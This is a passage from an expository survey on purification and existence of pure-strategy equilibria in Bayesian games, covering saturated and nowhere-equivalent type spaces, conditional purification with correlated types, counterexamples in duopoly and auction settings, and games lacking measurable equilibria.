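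Payoffs may be any bounded measurable functions of the actions and the state of the world, which includes everyone's information. In an auction for an oil tract, one bidder's survey could change the tract's value to every other bidder in any measurable way. For every behavioral strategy there is then a pure strategy that gives the same joint distribution of actions and payoff-relevant events, whatever strategies the other players use. This is stronger than strong purification because it preserves the joint distribution of actions and realized payoffs as well as the expected payoffs.

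The proof works because everything the others could learn about a player, and everything that affects payoffs, depends on only a countably generated part of her saturated information. Suppose her information consists of uncountably many coin flips and a rival observes countably many of them. She can still base her choice on flips the rival has not seen. Earlier theorems on Loeb and saturated spaces required each player's payoff to depend only on her own information and on a common variable with countably many values. They also required the players' information to be independent given that variable. The new theorem's assumptions don't guarantee that there is a behavioral equilibrium to purify.

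### Why nothing less than saturation will do

The converse results show that no condition on the type space alone that is weaker than saturation guarantees purification. Podczeck (2009) and Loeb and Sun proved that if an atomless space is not saturated, some behavioral strategy on it has no exact pure substitute. Keisler and Sun's proof adapts the example of $t$ or $-t$. If the space is not saturated, countably many events generate all the others on some event $D$ of positive probability. The types in $D$ then behave like the unit interval, in that a uniform number $s(t)$ determines every event inside $D$, up to null sets. If the player randomizes evenly between $s(t)$ and $-s(t)$ on $D$ and plays 0 elsewhere, no pure strategy has the same distribution of actions and meets the support condition.

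Khan and Zhang proved in 2014 that if every player's type space is saturated, a pure equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players, compact metric action sets, private values and conditionally independent types. Conversely, if action sets are uncountable and every such game on given type spaces has a pure equilibrium, those type spaces must be saturated. *Existence of pure-strategy equilibria in Bayesian games* strengthens the converse by showing that existence can fail even when only one player's type space is not saturated.

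The two-player game shows how a single unsaturated type space can cause the failure. Suppose player 1's space is not saturated, and let $D$ and $s(t)$ be as above. Give her types in $D$ the payoffs of the two-player game, with $s(t)$ in place of her type, and let her other types lose $|a_1|$, so that they play 0. Player 2 has the payoffs of the original game, with a uniform number computed from his type, and his type space may be saturated. By the earlier calculation, in any equilibrium player 1 still chooses each sign with probability one half at almost every value of $s(t)$ below 1/2. But $s(t)$ determines everything she can observe in $D$, so a pure strategy fixes the sign at almost every value.

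Saturated types are necessary to guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game in the class, but an individual game with uncountable action sets, such as the all-pay auction, may have one without them.

Keisler and Sun proved a parallel result for large games with continuous payoffs and a fixed uncountable compact metric action set. Every such game on a given atomless space of players has a pure equilibrium if and only if the space is saturated.

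### Are saturated types realistic?

Most applied models take types from an interval or a Euclidean space, and no such type space is saturated. Hosoya and Yu therefore read Khan and Zhang's characterization as a kind of impossibility theorem. They think players in real strategic situations are unlikely to receive signals as varied as saturation requires. Similarly, He and colleagues object that Loeb and saturated spaces exclude the type spaces economists normally use.

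One reply is that the unit interval is an idealization too, since nobody can observe a number to infinitely many digits. Saturated spaces can be seen as another idealization of a model with a large finite number of types. Suppose that in the two-player game each player's type is $k/N$, with $k=0,\dots,N-1$ equally likely. Let both players play $k/N$ when $k$ is even and $-k/N$ when $k$ is odd. The positive and negative actions nearly cancel, and no type can gain more than $1/N$ by deviating. The unit interval, as the limit for large $N$, keeps the position of each type but loses the distinction between even and odd $k$. A Loeb space with infinitely large $N$ keeps both, and the same strategies form an exact equilibrium there.

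Results of Keisler and Sun support this interpretation. If $s(t)$ is atomless, pure strategies on any atomless space can approximate every joint distribution of $s(t)$ and an action. Saturated spaces are exactly the atomless spaces on which, whenever a sequence of pure strategies approximates such a distribution, some pure strategy attains it. Keisler and Sun also show that several theorems, including the existence of pure equilibria in large games, hold on every saturated space if they hold on one. They suggest that Loeb spaces built by counting an infinitely large finite set can serve as the prototype. This is a good reason to trust saturated models as descriptions of large finite games, but it also means that an exact equilibrium in a saturated model may correspond only to an approximate one in the finite game.

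Types in a saturated space can still be numbers between 0 and 1. Wang and Zhang mention a construction that extends the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ to a saturated space. All the usual events keep their probabilities, but the player can also distinguish sets for which the ordinary uniform distribution does not define a probability. Relabeling the points of an atomless Loeb space as numbers in $[0,1]$ does not produce such an extension, because Keisler and Sun prove in *Loeb Measures and Borel Algebras* that the events resulting from any one-to-one correspondence omit some Borel sets. It is hard to say what a bidder would have to observe to recognize that her type lies in one of the additional sets, so the extension does little to answer Hosoya and Yu's objection.

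Greinecker and Podczeck have a different doubt, based on their own proof. The wheel is independent of everything that affects payoffs or that the other players know, so a player who consults it is in effect tossing a private coin. They see no conceptual reason to distinguish her strategy from a mixed one, and conclude that such purifications are "not pure enough", unlike the classical ones with finitely many actions, which need no such coin. They recommend looking for pure equilibria in games with simpler private information, by exploiting each game's structure.

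## Can ordinary type spaces suffice when actions form a continuum and types are correlated?

Saturated types supply spare randomness whatever the payoffs are. Ordinary types, such as numbers or vectors, can also supply it if part of each type does not affect payoffs. For independent types, this idea leads to a clean theorem. When types are correlated, that part may still influence a player's beliefs and so her best action, which an existence theorem from 2021 does not account for.

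### A spare coordinate

We have seen that if a player's type is a pair $(x,z)$, uniform on the unit square, and only $x$ affects payoffs, she can use $z$ to choose between $x$ and $-x$. This works for every randomized strategy that depends only on $x$, because $z$ can serve as the uniform random draw.

The type can also be a single number. Suppose $t$ is uniform on the unit interval and payoffs depend only on its odd-numbered binary digits. Those digits then form $x$, and the even-numbered digits form $z$. So the unit interval contains enough randomness as long as payoffs don't depend on all of it.

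However, one payoff-irrelevant bit in each player's type is not enough to replace every randomized strategy by a pure one. In the variant of the two-player game where payoffs depend on the type $t$ only through $x$, with $x=2t$ for $t<1/2$ and $x=2t-1$ for $t\ge1/2$, each $x$ comes from two equally likely types. A player can therefore replace an even randomization between $x$ and $-x$ by playing $x$ at one type and $-x$ at the other. But no pure strategy plays $x$ with probability 1/3 and $-x$ with probability 2/3 at every $x$, because two equally likely types can only produce probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1.

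### Nowhere equivalence

The condition that separates these cases compares two sigma-algebras. Let $\mathcal T$ contain all the events a player can distinguish, and let $\mathcal G$ be a smaller sigma-algebra representing her payoff-relevant information. Then $\mathcal T$ is nowhere equivalent to $\mathcal G$ if every event $D$ in $\mathcal T$ of positive probability has a part $D_0$, also in $\mathcal T$, that differs from $D\cap G$ with positive probability for every $G$ in $\mathcal G$. Equivalently, there is no $\mathcal G$-atom, an event of positive probability inside which $\mathcal G$ determines everything the player observes.

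The square has no $\mathcal G$-atom when $\mathcal G$ contains the events that depend only on $x$. In the single-coin example, $D=[0,1/2)$ is a $\mathcal G$-atom because $x$ determines $t$ on $D$.

The same condition has several names. Askoura and Sbihi call $\mathcal G$ "coarser" than $\mathcal T$, and trace an equivalent notion, "atomless over" $\mathcal G$, to the older literature on conditional expectations. Another equivalent form, used by He and colleagues, is that for arbitrarily large $k$, the type space splits into $k$ equally likely events, each independent of $\mathcal G$. On the square, $k$ horizontal strips of equal height satisfy this.

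An atomless space is saturated exactly when its sigma-algebra is nowhere equivalent to every countably generated sub-sigma-algebra. Saturated types therefore provide enough variation for randomization in every game, whereas a particular game only needs enough variation beyond its own payoff-relevant information. The sigma-algebra of every atomless space is nowhere equivalent to some atomless sub-sigma-algebra, so no atomless type space is ruled out in advance.

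### Independent types

In *On the diffuseness of incomplete information game*, Wei He and Xiang Sun apply this comparison to games with independent types and private values. (The 2019 paper on finite actions is by Wei He and Yeneng Sun.) Their condition, relative diffuseness, is that each player's sigma-algebra $\mathcal T_i$ is atomless and nowhere equivalent to a countably generated $\mathcal G_i$ that determines how her type affects her payoff. They suggest that communication and learning may give a player information that doesn't affect her payoffs.

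Under relative diffuseness, a pure equilibrium exists for any compact metric action sets if payoffs are continuous in actions. He and Sun prove this without first finding a randomized equilibrium. With independent types and private values, opponents care only about the distribution of a player's actions. So we can start from a list of action distributions, one per player, and find each type's best replies to it, which depend on the type only through $\mathcal G_i$. We then take all the pure strategies that choose a best reply at almost every type, and collect the action distributions they produce. If this collection is convex and compact and varies suitably with the initial list, a fixed-point theorem gives a list of distributions that pure best replies reproduce.

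Convexity and compactness both failed on the unit interval for strategies that choose between $t$ and $-t$, but both hold on the square for strategies that choose between $x$ and $-x$. The strategies on the square produce every distribution on $[-1,1]$ under which the absolute value of the action is uniform, because a player can choose $x$ with any probability $\pi(x)$ by choosing it when $z<\pi(x)$ and $-x$ otherwise.

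He and Sun also prove that if a behavioral strategy depends on the type only through $\mathcal G_i$, then some pure strategy gives every set of actions the same joint probability with every event in $\mathcal G_i$. They call this pure strategy an "undistinguishable purification" because payoffs and action frequencies agree on every payoff-relevant event, not just overall. A test function like the one used for finitely many actions also gives the support condition.

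### A condition for correlated types

He and colleagues extend the approach to correlated types and interdependent payoffs. They use the density-weighted payoffs $w_i$, which let us treat the types as independent. A game has decomposable coarser payoff-relevant information if each $\mathcal T_i$ is nowhere equivalent to $\mathcal G_i$ and, for some number $J$, every player's weighted payoff has the form

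$$w_i(a,t)=\sum_{j=1}^J w_i^j(a,t)\prod_{l=1}^n\rho_l^j(t_l).$$

Each function $w_i^j$ may depend on actions, but depends on types only through the sigma-algebras $\mathcal G_1,\dots,\mathcal G_n$. The factors $\rho_l^j$ are nonnegative and integrable. They don't depend on actions, but may depend on everything player $l$ observes.

The 2019 condition for finite actions has a similar sum but lets a player's own payoff depend on her type in any way. The formula here also restricts her own payoff. This restriction matters because the two-player game with no pure equilibrium satisfies the 2019 condition.

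A simple test shows which games the new definition excludes. Because there is no $\mathcal G_i$-atom, the conditional version of Lyapunov's theorem gives an event $S$ in $\mathcal T_i$ with

$$E\big[\rho_i^j1_S\,\big|\,\mathcal G_i\big]=\tfrac12E\big[\rho_i^j\,\big|\,\mathcal G_i\big]\qquad\text{for every } j.$$

The functions $w_l^j$ depend on $t_i$ only through $\mathcal G_i$, so for every action profile and almost all types of the other players, integrating any player's weighted payoff over $t_i$ in $S$ gives half of its integral over all $t_i$. If no event $S$ has this property, the game does not satisfy the definition for any choice of $\mathcal G_i$, $J$ and factors.

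Matching pennies on the triangle fails the test, because $S$ would have to contain half of $[0,t_2]$ for almost every type $t_2$ of player 2. The two-player game fails as well. If player 2 plays 0, player 1's payoff from $a\ge0$ is $-|t_1-a|$, so $S$ would have to satisfy

$$\int_S|t-a|\,dt=\frac12\int_0^1|t-a|\,dt\qquad\text{for every } a\in[0,1].$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $a$ gives $1_S(a)=1/2$ at almost every $a$.

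### A prior that needs two terms

He and colleagues illustrate the definition with a two-player game in which actions lie in $[0,1]$ and payoffs depend only on actions. Two unobserved states are equally likely. The types are uniform on the unit square in one state and have density $6t_1t_2^2$ in the other. Types are independent within each state, since $6t_1t_2^2$ is the product of $2t_1$ and $3t_2^2$.

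The marginal densities are $(1+2t_1)/2$ and $(1+3t_2^2)/2$. Dividing the joint density by their product and multiplying by the payoff gives

$$w_i(a,t)=2u_i(a)\,\frac{1}{1+2t_1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+3t_2^2}+12u_i(a)\,\frac{t_1}{1+2t_1}\cdot\frac{t_2^2}{1+3t_2^2}.$$

There is one term for each state. The action-dependent parts $2u_i(a)$ and $12u_i(a)$ don't depend on the types, so $\mathcal G_i$ can be any atomless sigma-algebra to which $\mathcal T_i$ is nowhere equivalent, such as the events that depend only on the odd-numbered digits.

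One term is not enough. To see this, compare the weighted payoffs at two different values $t_1$ and $t_1'$ and the same $t_2$. Their ratio is a constant times

$$\frac{1+6t_1t_2^2}{1+6t_1't_2^2}.$$

If there were only one term, the factor $\rho_2(t_2)$ would cancel from this ratio, so the ratio would depend on $t_2$ only through $\mathcal G_2$. But the ratio is strictly monotone in $t_2$, so it determines $t_2$. Therefore $\mathcal G_2$ would contain everything player 2 observes, up to null sets, and nowhere equivalence would fail.

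In this example we can construct a pure equilibrium explicitly. Without types, the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies when payoffs are continuous. To carry out these strategies, each player needs a number, computed from her type, that is uniform on $[0,1]$ in both states. The functions

$$r_1(t_1)=|2t_1-1|,\qquad r_2(t_2)=\tfrac12\Big|3t_2-\sqrt{4-3t_2^2}\Big|$$

provide such numbers. For player 1, $r_1\le c$ means that $t_1$ lies in an interval of length $c$ centered at 1/2, which has probability $c$ under the uniform density and under $2t_1$. For player 2, $r_2\le c$ means that $t_2$ lies in an interval $[\alpha,\beta]$ with $\beta-\alpha=c$ and $\alpha^2+\alpha\beta+\beta^2=1$. Its probability under $3t_2^2$ is $\beta^3-\alpha^3=(\beta-\alpha)(\alpha^2+\alpha\beta+\beta^2)=c$.

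Each player then uses her number $r_i$ to draw an action from her mixed strategy. Her actions have the same distribution in both states, so an opponent gains nothing from what his type reveals about the state. For instance, in the all-pay auction for a prize worth 1, where the equilibrium bids are uniform on $[0,1]$, the players can bid $r_1(t_1)$ and $r_2(t_2)$.

### Conditional purification

The general construction works in the same way. He and colleagues call a pure profile $f$ a conditional purification of a behavioral profile $g$ if it is strongly payoff equivalent to $g$, meets the support condition, and satisfies

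$$\int_D 1_B(f_i(t_i))\,\lambda_i(dt_i)=\int_D g_i(t_i;B)\,\lambda_i(dt_i)$$

for every player $i$, every $D$ in $\mathcal G_i$ and every Borel set $B$ of actions. If $g$ is an equilibrium, so is $f$.

If $g_i$ depends on the type only through $\mathcal G_i$, we can build a pure substitute for it from the event $S$ of the test. We include the constant function 1 among the factors $\rho_i^j$, so that $S$ also has conditional probability 1/2 given $\mathcal G_i$. We then split $S$ and its complement in half in the same sense, split the four resulting pieces, and repeat this indefinitely. At each stage, the half that contains $t_i$ determines one binary digit of a number $r_i(t_i)$. Given $\mathcal G_i$, this number is uniform on $[0,1]$, and it stays uniform if we weight the types by any of the factors. The player uses it as her randomizing device and plays $f_i(t_i)=h_i(t_i,r_i(t_i))$, where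 $h_i(t_i,r)$ has distribution $g_i(t_i)$ when $r$ is uniform.

For every factor and every Borel set $B$ of actions, this gives

$$E\big[\rho_i^j1_B(f_i)\,\big|\,\mathcal G_i\big]=g_i(\cdot\,;B)\,E\big[\rho_i^j\,\big|\,\mathcal G_i\big].$$

The weighted payoffs depend on $t_i$ only through $\mathcal G_i$ and these factors. Replacing $g_i$ by $f_i$ therefore leaves every player's expected payoff unchanged, whatever strategies the others use. The argument does not require payoffs to be continuous in actions.

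He and colleagues state the purification theorem for every behavioral profile, but it must be restricted to strategies that depend only on $\mathcal G_i$. For example, if payoffs are constant and each type $t$ is a single uniformly distributed number, the definition holds trivially. But the strategy that plays $t$ or $-t$ with equal probability has no pure substitute that has the same action distribution and meets the support condition. He and Sun include the restriction in their theorem for independent types.

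### A gap in the existence theorem

He and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that every game with decomposable coarser payoff-relevant information, compact action sets and payoffs continuous in actions has a pure equilibrium. They adapt the fixed-point argument for independent types. An opponent now cares about the conditional distribution of player $i$'s actions given $\mathcal G_i$, separately for each weighting $\rho_i^j$ of player $i$'s types. They look for a list of these conditional distributions that pure best replies reproduce.

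Given the others' conditional distributions, player $i$'s expected weighted payoff from action $a_i$ at type $t_i$ has the form

$$\sum_{j=1}^J\rho_i^j(t_i)\,W_i^j(a_i,t_i),$$

where $W_i^j$ depends on $t_i$ only through $\mathcal G_i$. The proof treats the whole sum, and hence the set of best replies, as if it too depended on $t_i$ only through $\mathcal G_i$. That is harmless if $J=1$, since a positive factor in front of $W_i^1$ does not affect which action is best. With two or more terms, the factors determine how much each term counts, so the best action may depend on everything the player observes.

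A counterexample shows that the conclusion can fail. Take the states and type distributions of the two-state penny game, and let $r=0$ in the flat state and $r=1$ in the rising state. Actions lie in $[-1,1]$, and the payoffs are

$$u_2=a_1a_2\max(|a_2|-|a_1|,0),\qquad u_1=-(|a_1|-r)^2-u_2.$$

Payoffs are continuous and depend only on actions and the state. As in the previous example, the weighted payoffs have one term per state, so the definition holds with $J=2$.

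A player 1 of type $t_1$ assigns the rising state probability $p(t_1)=2t_1/(1+2t_1)$. The expected value of $-(|a_1|-r)^2$ at this type is

$$-(|a_1|-p(t_1))^2-p(t_1)(1-p(t_1)),$$

so this part of the payoff is highest when $|a_1|=p(t_1)$. Let $K$ be the average of $p(t_1)(1-p(t_1))$. Player 1 can guarantee herself $-K$ by choosing $p(t_1)$ or $-p(t_1)$ with a fair coin, since $u_2$ then averages 0 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can guarantee himself 0 by playing 0. But the two expected payoffs add up to at most $-K$, and they reach $-K$ only if $|a_1|=p(t_1)$ at almost every type. So in every equilibrium player 1 plays $p(t_1)$ or $-p(t_1)$, and player 2 earns exactly 0.

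Player 2 must then be unable to gain by switching to any constant action $c$ or $-c$. This requires

$$E\big[a_1\max(c-|a_1|,0)\big]=0\qquad\text{for every } c\in(0,1].$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $c$ shows that, for almost every size, the positive and negative actions of that size are equally likely. Since $p$ is strictly increasing, each size comes from a single type, so player 1 must randomize evenly between the two signs at almost every type. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, but it has a behavioral one in which player 1 randomizes this way and player 2 always plays 0.

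Player 1's type never enters the payoff functions. It matters because she infers from it how likely each state is, and her best action reveals that belief exactly. We can repair the theorem by requiring $\mathcal G_i$ to also contain the events determined by the factors $\rho_i^j$. With finitely many states, each player must then have spare information beyond both her payoff-relevant information and her belief about the state. The weighted payoffs then depend on types only through the sigma-algebras $\mathcal G_i$, a single term is enough, and the fixed-point argument works. He and Sun remark that their theorem for independent types extends to finitely many common states. That extension needs the same amendment.

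Sums with several terms remain useful for purification. With density $6t_1t_2^2$, payoffs don't depend on the state, so the game has an equilibrium in which players ignore their types. We can purify this equilibrium with the two-term formula.

### Two firms with private signals

He and colleagues apply their theorem to a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose quantities. The market is in a boom with probability 1/3 and in a recession with probability 2/3, and neither firm observes the state. Firm $i$ observes a pair $(x_i,z_i)$. The number $x_i$ describes market conditions such as demand, regulation and costs, and may affect both firms' profits. It is uniform on $[0,1]$ and independent of everything else. The number $z_i$ is only a signal about the state. Given the state, the signals are independent, each with density $\tfrac12+z$ in a boom and $2z$ in a recession.

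The marginal density of $z_i$ is $(1+10z_i)/6$. Writing $H$ for the boom and $L$ for the recession, we get

$$w_i(a,t)=\frac13u_i(a,H,x_1,x_2)\prod_{l=1}^2\frac{3(1+2z_l)}{1+10z_l}+\frac23u_i(a,L,x_1,x_2)\prod_{l=1}^2\frac{12z_l}{1+10z_l}.$$

If $\mathcal G_i$ contains the events that depend only on $x_i$, the game satisfies the definition with two terms. It therefore has a pure equilibrium for all bounded and continuous profit functions, as He and colleagues conclude.

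However, $z_i$ also affects how much a firm wants to produce, because it changes the firm's belief about a boom. A firm with signal $z_i$ assigns probability $(1+2z_i)/(1+10z_i)$ to a boom, which falls from 1 at $z_i=0$ to 3/11 at $z_i=1$. With linear demand and constant unit costs, a pure equilibrium still exists. Expected profit is then strictly concave in the firm's own quantity, so each type has only one best reply and every equilibrium is pure.

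For arbitrary continuous payoffs the claim is false. Let $\gamma$ be Hilbert's space-filling curve, which is continuous and passes through every point of the unit square. In the counterexample above, replace the first term of $u_1$ by minus the squared distance between $\gamma(|a_1|)$ and the point $(x_1,r)$, where $r$ is 1 in a boom and 0 in a recession. The best size of player 1's action is now one at which the curve passes through the point whose coordinates are $x_1$ and the probability she assigns to a boom. Except on a null set, this size determines both $x_1$ and $z_1$, so she again has no private information left with which to randomize the sign. Relabeling $[-1,1]$ as a range of quantities gives a game with the duopoly's information structure and no pure equilibrium. Its payoffs are bounded and continuous, though no real market has them.

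If each firm also observes a third uniform number, independent of everything else, the difficulty disappears for every continuous payoff function. Then $\mathcal G_i$ can contain all events about $x_i$ and $z_i$, and the firm can use the third number to randomize.

### An auction with discontinuous payoffs

An all-pay auction that He and colleagues study has a similar information structure. Each of $n$ bidders observes one number that may affect everyone's value and another that is only a signal about an unobserved state drawn from a finite set. Winning is worth at least as much as losing, and both values may depend on the state and the bids. Bidders who tie for the highest bid may have unequal chances of winning, and these chances may depend on the bids.

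Payoffs jump at ties, so the fixed-point argument for continuous payoffs doesn't apply. He and colleagues instead use an existence theorem of Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean for behavioral equilibria in games with discontinuous payoffs. Its first main requirement here is that the sum of the bidders' payoffs must not jump down in the limit, which holds because a tie affects who wins but not the total. The second is that each bidder must have a slightly different strategy that keeps her payoff from falling by more than a small amount when the others change their bids a little. She can get one by raising every bid slightly, up to the maximum bid.

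Conditional purification doesn't require continuity, so He and colleagues then purify the behavioral equilibrium. But this step is valid only if the equilibrium strategies depend on types through $\mathcal G_i$ alone, and this condition can fail because bidders may want to use their signals about the state. As in the duopoly, giving each bidder an additional independent number solves the problem. The existence theorem then applies to the auction in which bidders see only the original two numbers, and bidders can use the additional number to purify that auction's equilibrium.

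### What the necessity theorem proves

He and colleagues also describe their condition as necessary for pure equilibria. They fix the players, the type spaces, atomless sigma-algebras $\mathcal G_i$ of payoff-relevant information, and an infinite compact action set. They then prove that the condition holds if every game in a certain class has a pure equilibrium. In this class, payoffs don't depend on types, but types may be correlated.

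The proof constructs particular games from the class. Each of two players computes a number from her information in $\mathcal G_i$, and this number determines all of $\mathcal G_i$ up to null sets. The prior correlates the two numbers in the same way as the types on the triangle. The payoffs make every action outside a set of $m$ actions strictly worse than one of those $m$. The proof arranges these $m$ actions in a cycle. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if they choose the same action and loses 1 to player 2 if player 2 chooses the next action in the cycle. Otherwise neither wins anything. With $m=2$ this is matching pennies.

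In equilibrium, player 1 must choose each of the $m$ actions with probability $1/m$ given $\mathcal G_1$. A pure strategy can do this only if her types split into $m$ equally likely events independent of $\mathcal G_1$. Since $m$ is arbitrary, $\mathcal T_1$ must be nowhere equivalent to $\mathcal G_1$, and the same reasoning applies to the other players.

The argument establishes only the part of the definition that concerns nowhere equivalence. In the constructed games, the density depends on types only through the sigma-algebras $\mathcal G_i$, so the weighted payoffs already have the required form, with a single term. The proof therefore doesn't show that weighted payoffs must be finite sums of this kind in other games.

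A game can violate the theorem's condition and still have a pure equilibrium. Suppose that types are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and player $i$'s payoff is $-|a_i-t_i|$. This game fails the halving test for the same reason as the two-player game, so it violates the condition for every choice of $\mathcal G_i$. But playing $a_i=t_i$ is a pure equilibrium.

For purification, the necessity proof uses independent types and a player whose payoff is

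$$-\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}(a_i-x_i-j)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a uniform number that determines $\mathcal G_i$ up to null sets. The actions $x_i,x_i+1,\dots,x_i+m-1$ are all optimal, and the behavioral strategy gives each of them probability $1/m$. A conditional purification must again split the types into $m$ equally likely events independent of $\mathcal G_i$. The strategy itself depends only on $\mathcal G_i$, so nowhere equivalence is necessary even for the restricted purification theorem.

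## What if the types have no joint density?

Purification starts from an equilibrium in randomized strategies. Milgrom and Weber's theorem guarantees that one exists under the density condition. Without that condition, a game may have no equilibrium at all, even if each player has only two actions.

We saw that the density condition fails when two players observe the same uniform number, so that their types lie on a diagonal. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* explains this failure in terms of beliefs. A player who observes $w$ is certain that the other player's type is also $w$. The density condition requires a single distribution that gives positive probability to every event that some type considers possible. In this example, the distribution would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many values of $w$, which is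 impossible.

This game still has an equilibrium. Once both players know $w$, they face a game of complete information, and they can select an equilibrium for each $w$ in a measurable way. The difficulties begin when the players' information overlaps but nobody knows exactly what the others know.

### Four games without equilibria

The counterexamples differ in how closely players can approximate an equilibrium. In a Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no player can raise her overall expected payoff by more than $\varepsilon$. In a Bayesian $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, almost no type can raise its own expected payoff by more than $\varepsilon$. The two notions agree when $\varepsilon=0$, but the Bayesian one is stricter when $\varepsilon>0$, because a Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibrium lets a small set of types make large mistakes.

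*Games of incomplete information, ergodic theory, and the measurability of equilibria* (Simon, 2003) gave the first example, a game with three players and two actions each that has no exact equilibrium, pure or randomized. Nature draws a doubly infinite sequence of the letters a and b. Player 1 can't distinguish it from its mirror image about position 0, and players 2 and 3 can't distinguish it from its mirror image about the point halfway between positions 0 and 1. Together, the two reflections shift the sequence by one position, and Simon shows that no measurable strategies satisfy the equilibrium conditions along these shifts. The game does have $\varepsilon$-equilibria for every $\varepsilon>0$.

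Hellman (2014), in *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria*, constructed a game with only two players that has no Bayesian $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$, although it does have Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibria. Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria*, constructed a three-player game that lacks even a Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/1000. According to Jacobovic, Levy and Solan (2026), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, Simon and Tomkowicz gave a two-player game in 2023 that has no Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$.

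These results concern measurable strategies, the only ones with well-defined expected payoffs. Equilibria do exist if non-measurable strategies are allowed, and in the 2018 game some of them even prescribe a pure action at almost every type. Simon and Tomkowicz (2022), in *A measure theoretic paradox from a continuous colouring rule*, argue against what they describe as a widespread hope in economic theory, that existence can be restored by using finitely additive probabilities, under which more strategies count as measurable. *A Continuous Paradoxical Colouring Rule Using Group Action* (2021) cites a game with no approximate equilibrium even in this larger class of strategies, provided that the extended probabilities respect the players' beliefs.

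### How Hellman's game works

The 2012 working version of Hellman's article contains an explicit game, adapted from Yehuda Levy's model of overlapping generations. Nature draws a generation $n=1,2,3,\dots$ with probability $2^{-n}$ and a sequence $x=(x_0,x_1,\dots)$ of independent signs, each 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The successor of the state $(n,x)$ is $(n+1,(x_1,x_2,\dots))$. Every state after the first generation therefore has two predecessors, which differ only in their first sign.

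One player is in charge of the odd generations and the other of the even ones. Each type of a player is in charge of exactly one state, and only that state affects its payoff. Beyond the first generation, a type assigns probability 1/3 each to its own state and that state's two predecessors. The opponent is in charge of that state's successor and can't distinguish the two states, so he takes the same action in both. In effect, each type plays against the type in charge of the next state.

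The actions are U and D. If the opposing type chooses U with probability $q$, the expected payoffs are, up to a positive factor,

| | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0=1$ | $q$ | $0.3$ |
| $x_0=-1$ | $0.7$ | $q$ |

If the opposing type plays a pure action, the best reply is to copy it when $x_0=1$ and to do the opposite when $x_0=-1$.

Almost no type can randomize in equilibrium. Randomizing requires $q=0.3$ if $x_0=1$ and $q=0.7$ if $x_0=-1$. The two predecessors of a state face the same $q$, so at most one of them randomizes, and neither does if the action at the successor is pure. So the share of types that randomize in generation $n$ is at most half the share in generation $n+1$, a quarter of the share in generation $n+2$, and so on, and must therefore be zero.

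Now let $s_n(x)$ be 1 if the type in charge of $(n,x)$ chooses U and $-1$ if it chooses D. The best replies give

$$s_n(x)=x_0\,s_{n+1}(x_1,x_2,\dots)=x_0x_1\cdots x_k\,s_{n+k+1}(x_{k+1},x_{k+2},\dots).$$

Given the first $k$ signs $x_0,\dots,x_{k-1}$, the next sign $x_k$ is a fair coin flip, independent of all later signs. So for every $k$, the conditional expectation of $s_n$ given the first $k$ signs is 0. If $s_n$ is measurable, these conditional expectations converge to $s_n$ at almost every $x$. This is impossible because $s_n$ is never 0, so the game has no measurable equilibrium.

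The argument still works when strategies are only approximately optimal. If no type can gain more than some $\varepsilon<1/100$ by deviating, in the units of the table, then almost every type takes one action with probability at least 0.95, and these most likely actions follow the same rule.

A Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is easy to construct. Let all types from generation $N$ on choose U, and let the earlier generations choose best replies, working backward from generation $N-1$. Their actions depend on finitely many signs and are therefore measurable. Only types in charge of generation $N$ or later can gain by deviating, and these generations have total probability $2^{-(N-1)}$. Simon and Tomkowicz compare such a set of types to a firewall, because it contains the difficulties of measurability. In their own game, the best action depends on two other decisions, each of which depends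 on two more. Roughly speaking, cutting off a branching tree leaves a last generation about as large as all the earlier ones combined, so the mistakes can no longer be confined to a set of small probability.

Hellman's game has an equilibrium if strategies need not be measurable. States linked through successors and predecessors form countable families. In each family we can choose U or D arbitrarily at one state, and the rule determines the actions at all the others. Each family therefore has an equilibrium, but no way of choosing one for every family produces measurable strategies.

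### When separate equilibria fit together

Such a family is a common knowledge component, a smallest set of states such that, when the true state is in it, all players know this, know that the others know it, and so on. In *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, Hellman and Levy (2017) determined when equilibria on separate components can be combined into an equilibrium of the whole game. Their games have finitely many actions, and each type gives positive probability to the true state and considers at most countably many states possible. Every component is then countable and has an equilibrium.

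Whether an equilibrium must exist depends on whether common knowledge is smooth, which means that a measurable function can label the states so that two states have the same label exactly when they belong to the same component. If common knowledge is smooth, every game with bounded payoffs has a measurable equilibrium. The proof uses smoothness to number the states of each component measurably. The players can then apply one measurable rule that selects an equilibrium for every game on a numbered list of states. If common knowledge isn't smooth, some choice of beliefs and payoffs with the same components gives a game with no Bayesian $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$. The proof embeds Hellman's game in the given structure.

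In one of their examples, the state is a real number $\omega$, player 1 observes $|\omega|$ and player 2 observes $|\omega+1|$. Player 1 cannot distinguish $\omega$ from its reflection about 0, and player 2 cannot distinguish it from its reflection about $-1$. Applying one reflection after the other shifts $\omega$ by 2, so each component contains exactly one number in $[0,1]$, which can label the component.

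In another example, the components on part of the state space link each $x$ in $[0,1)$ to the numbers obtained by adding integer multiples of a fixed irrational number $c$ to $x$ and dropping the integer part. Common knowledge is not smooth in this example. If it were, some measurable set would contain exactly one number from each component. The shifts of that set by integer multiples of $c$, again dropping the integer part, would be disjoint sets of equal measure that fill the interval, which is impossible because infinitely many equal numbers cannot add up to 1.

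### Players ranked by what they know

Jacobovic and colleagues prove existence for a different class of games, in which the players can be ordered so that each knows the types of all who follow. They call this nested information. For example, a firm's managers may know everything its large investors know, and the large investors may know everything its small investors know. Every such game has an exact Bayesian equilibrium if there are finitely many players and actions, payoffs are bounded, and the type spaces are complete separable metric spaces. Payoffs may depend on all players' types in any measurable way.

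Nested information satisfies the density condition only if every player except the best informed has, up to null sets, at most countably many types. If one player can compute another's continuously distributed type from her own, the pair of types lies on a graph that has measure zero under the product of the marginals. Hellman and Levy's theorem doesn't cover nested information in general either, because the components can be uncountable.

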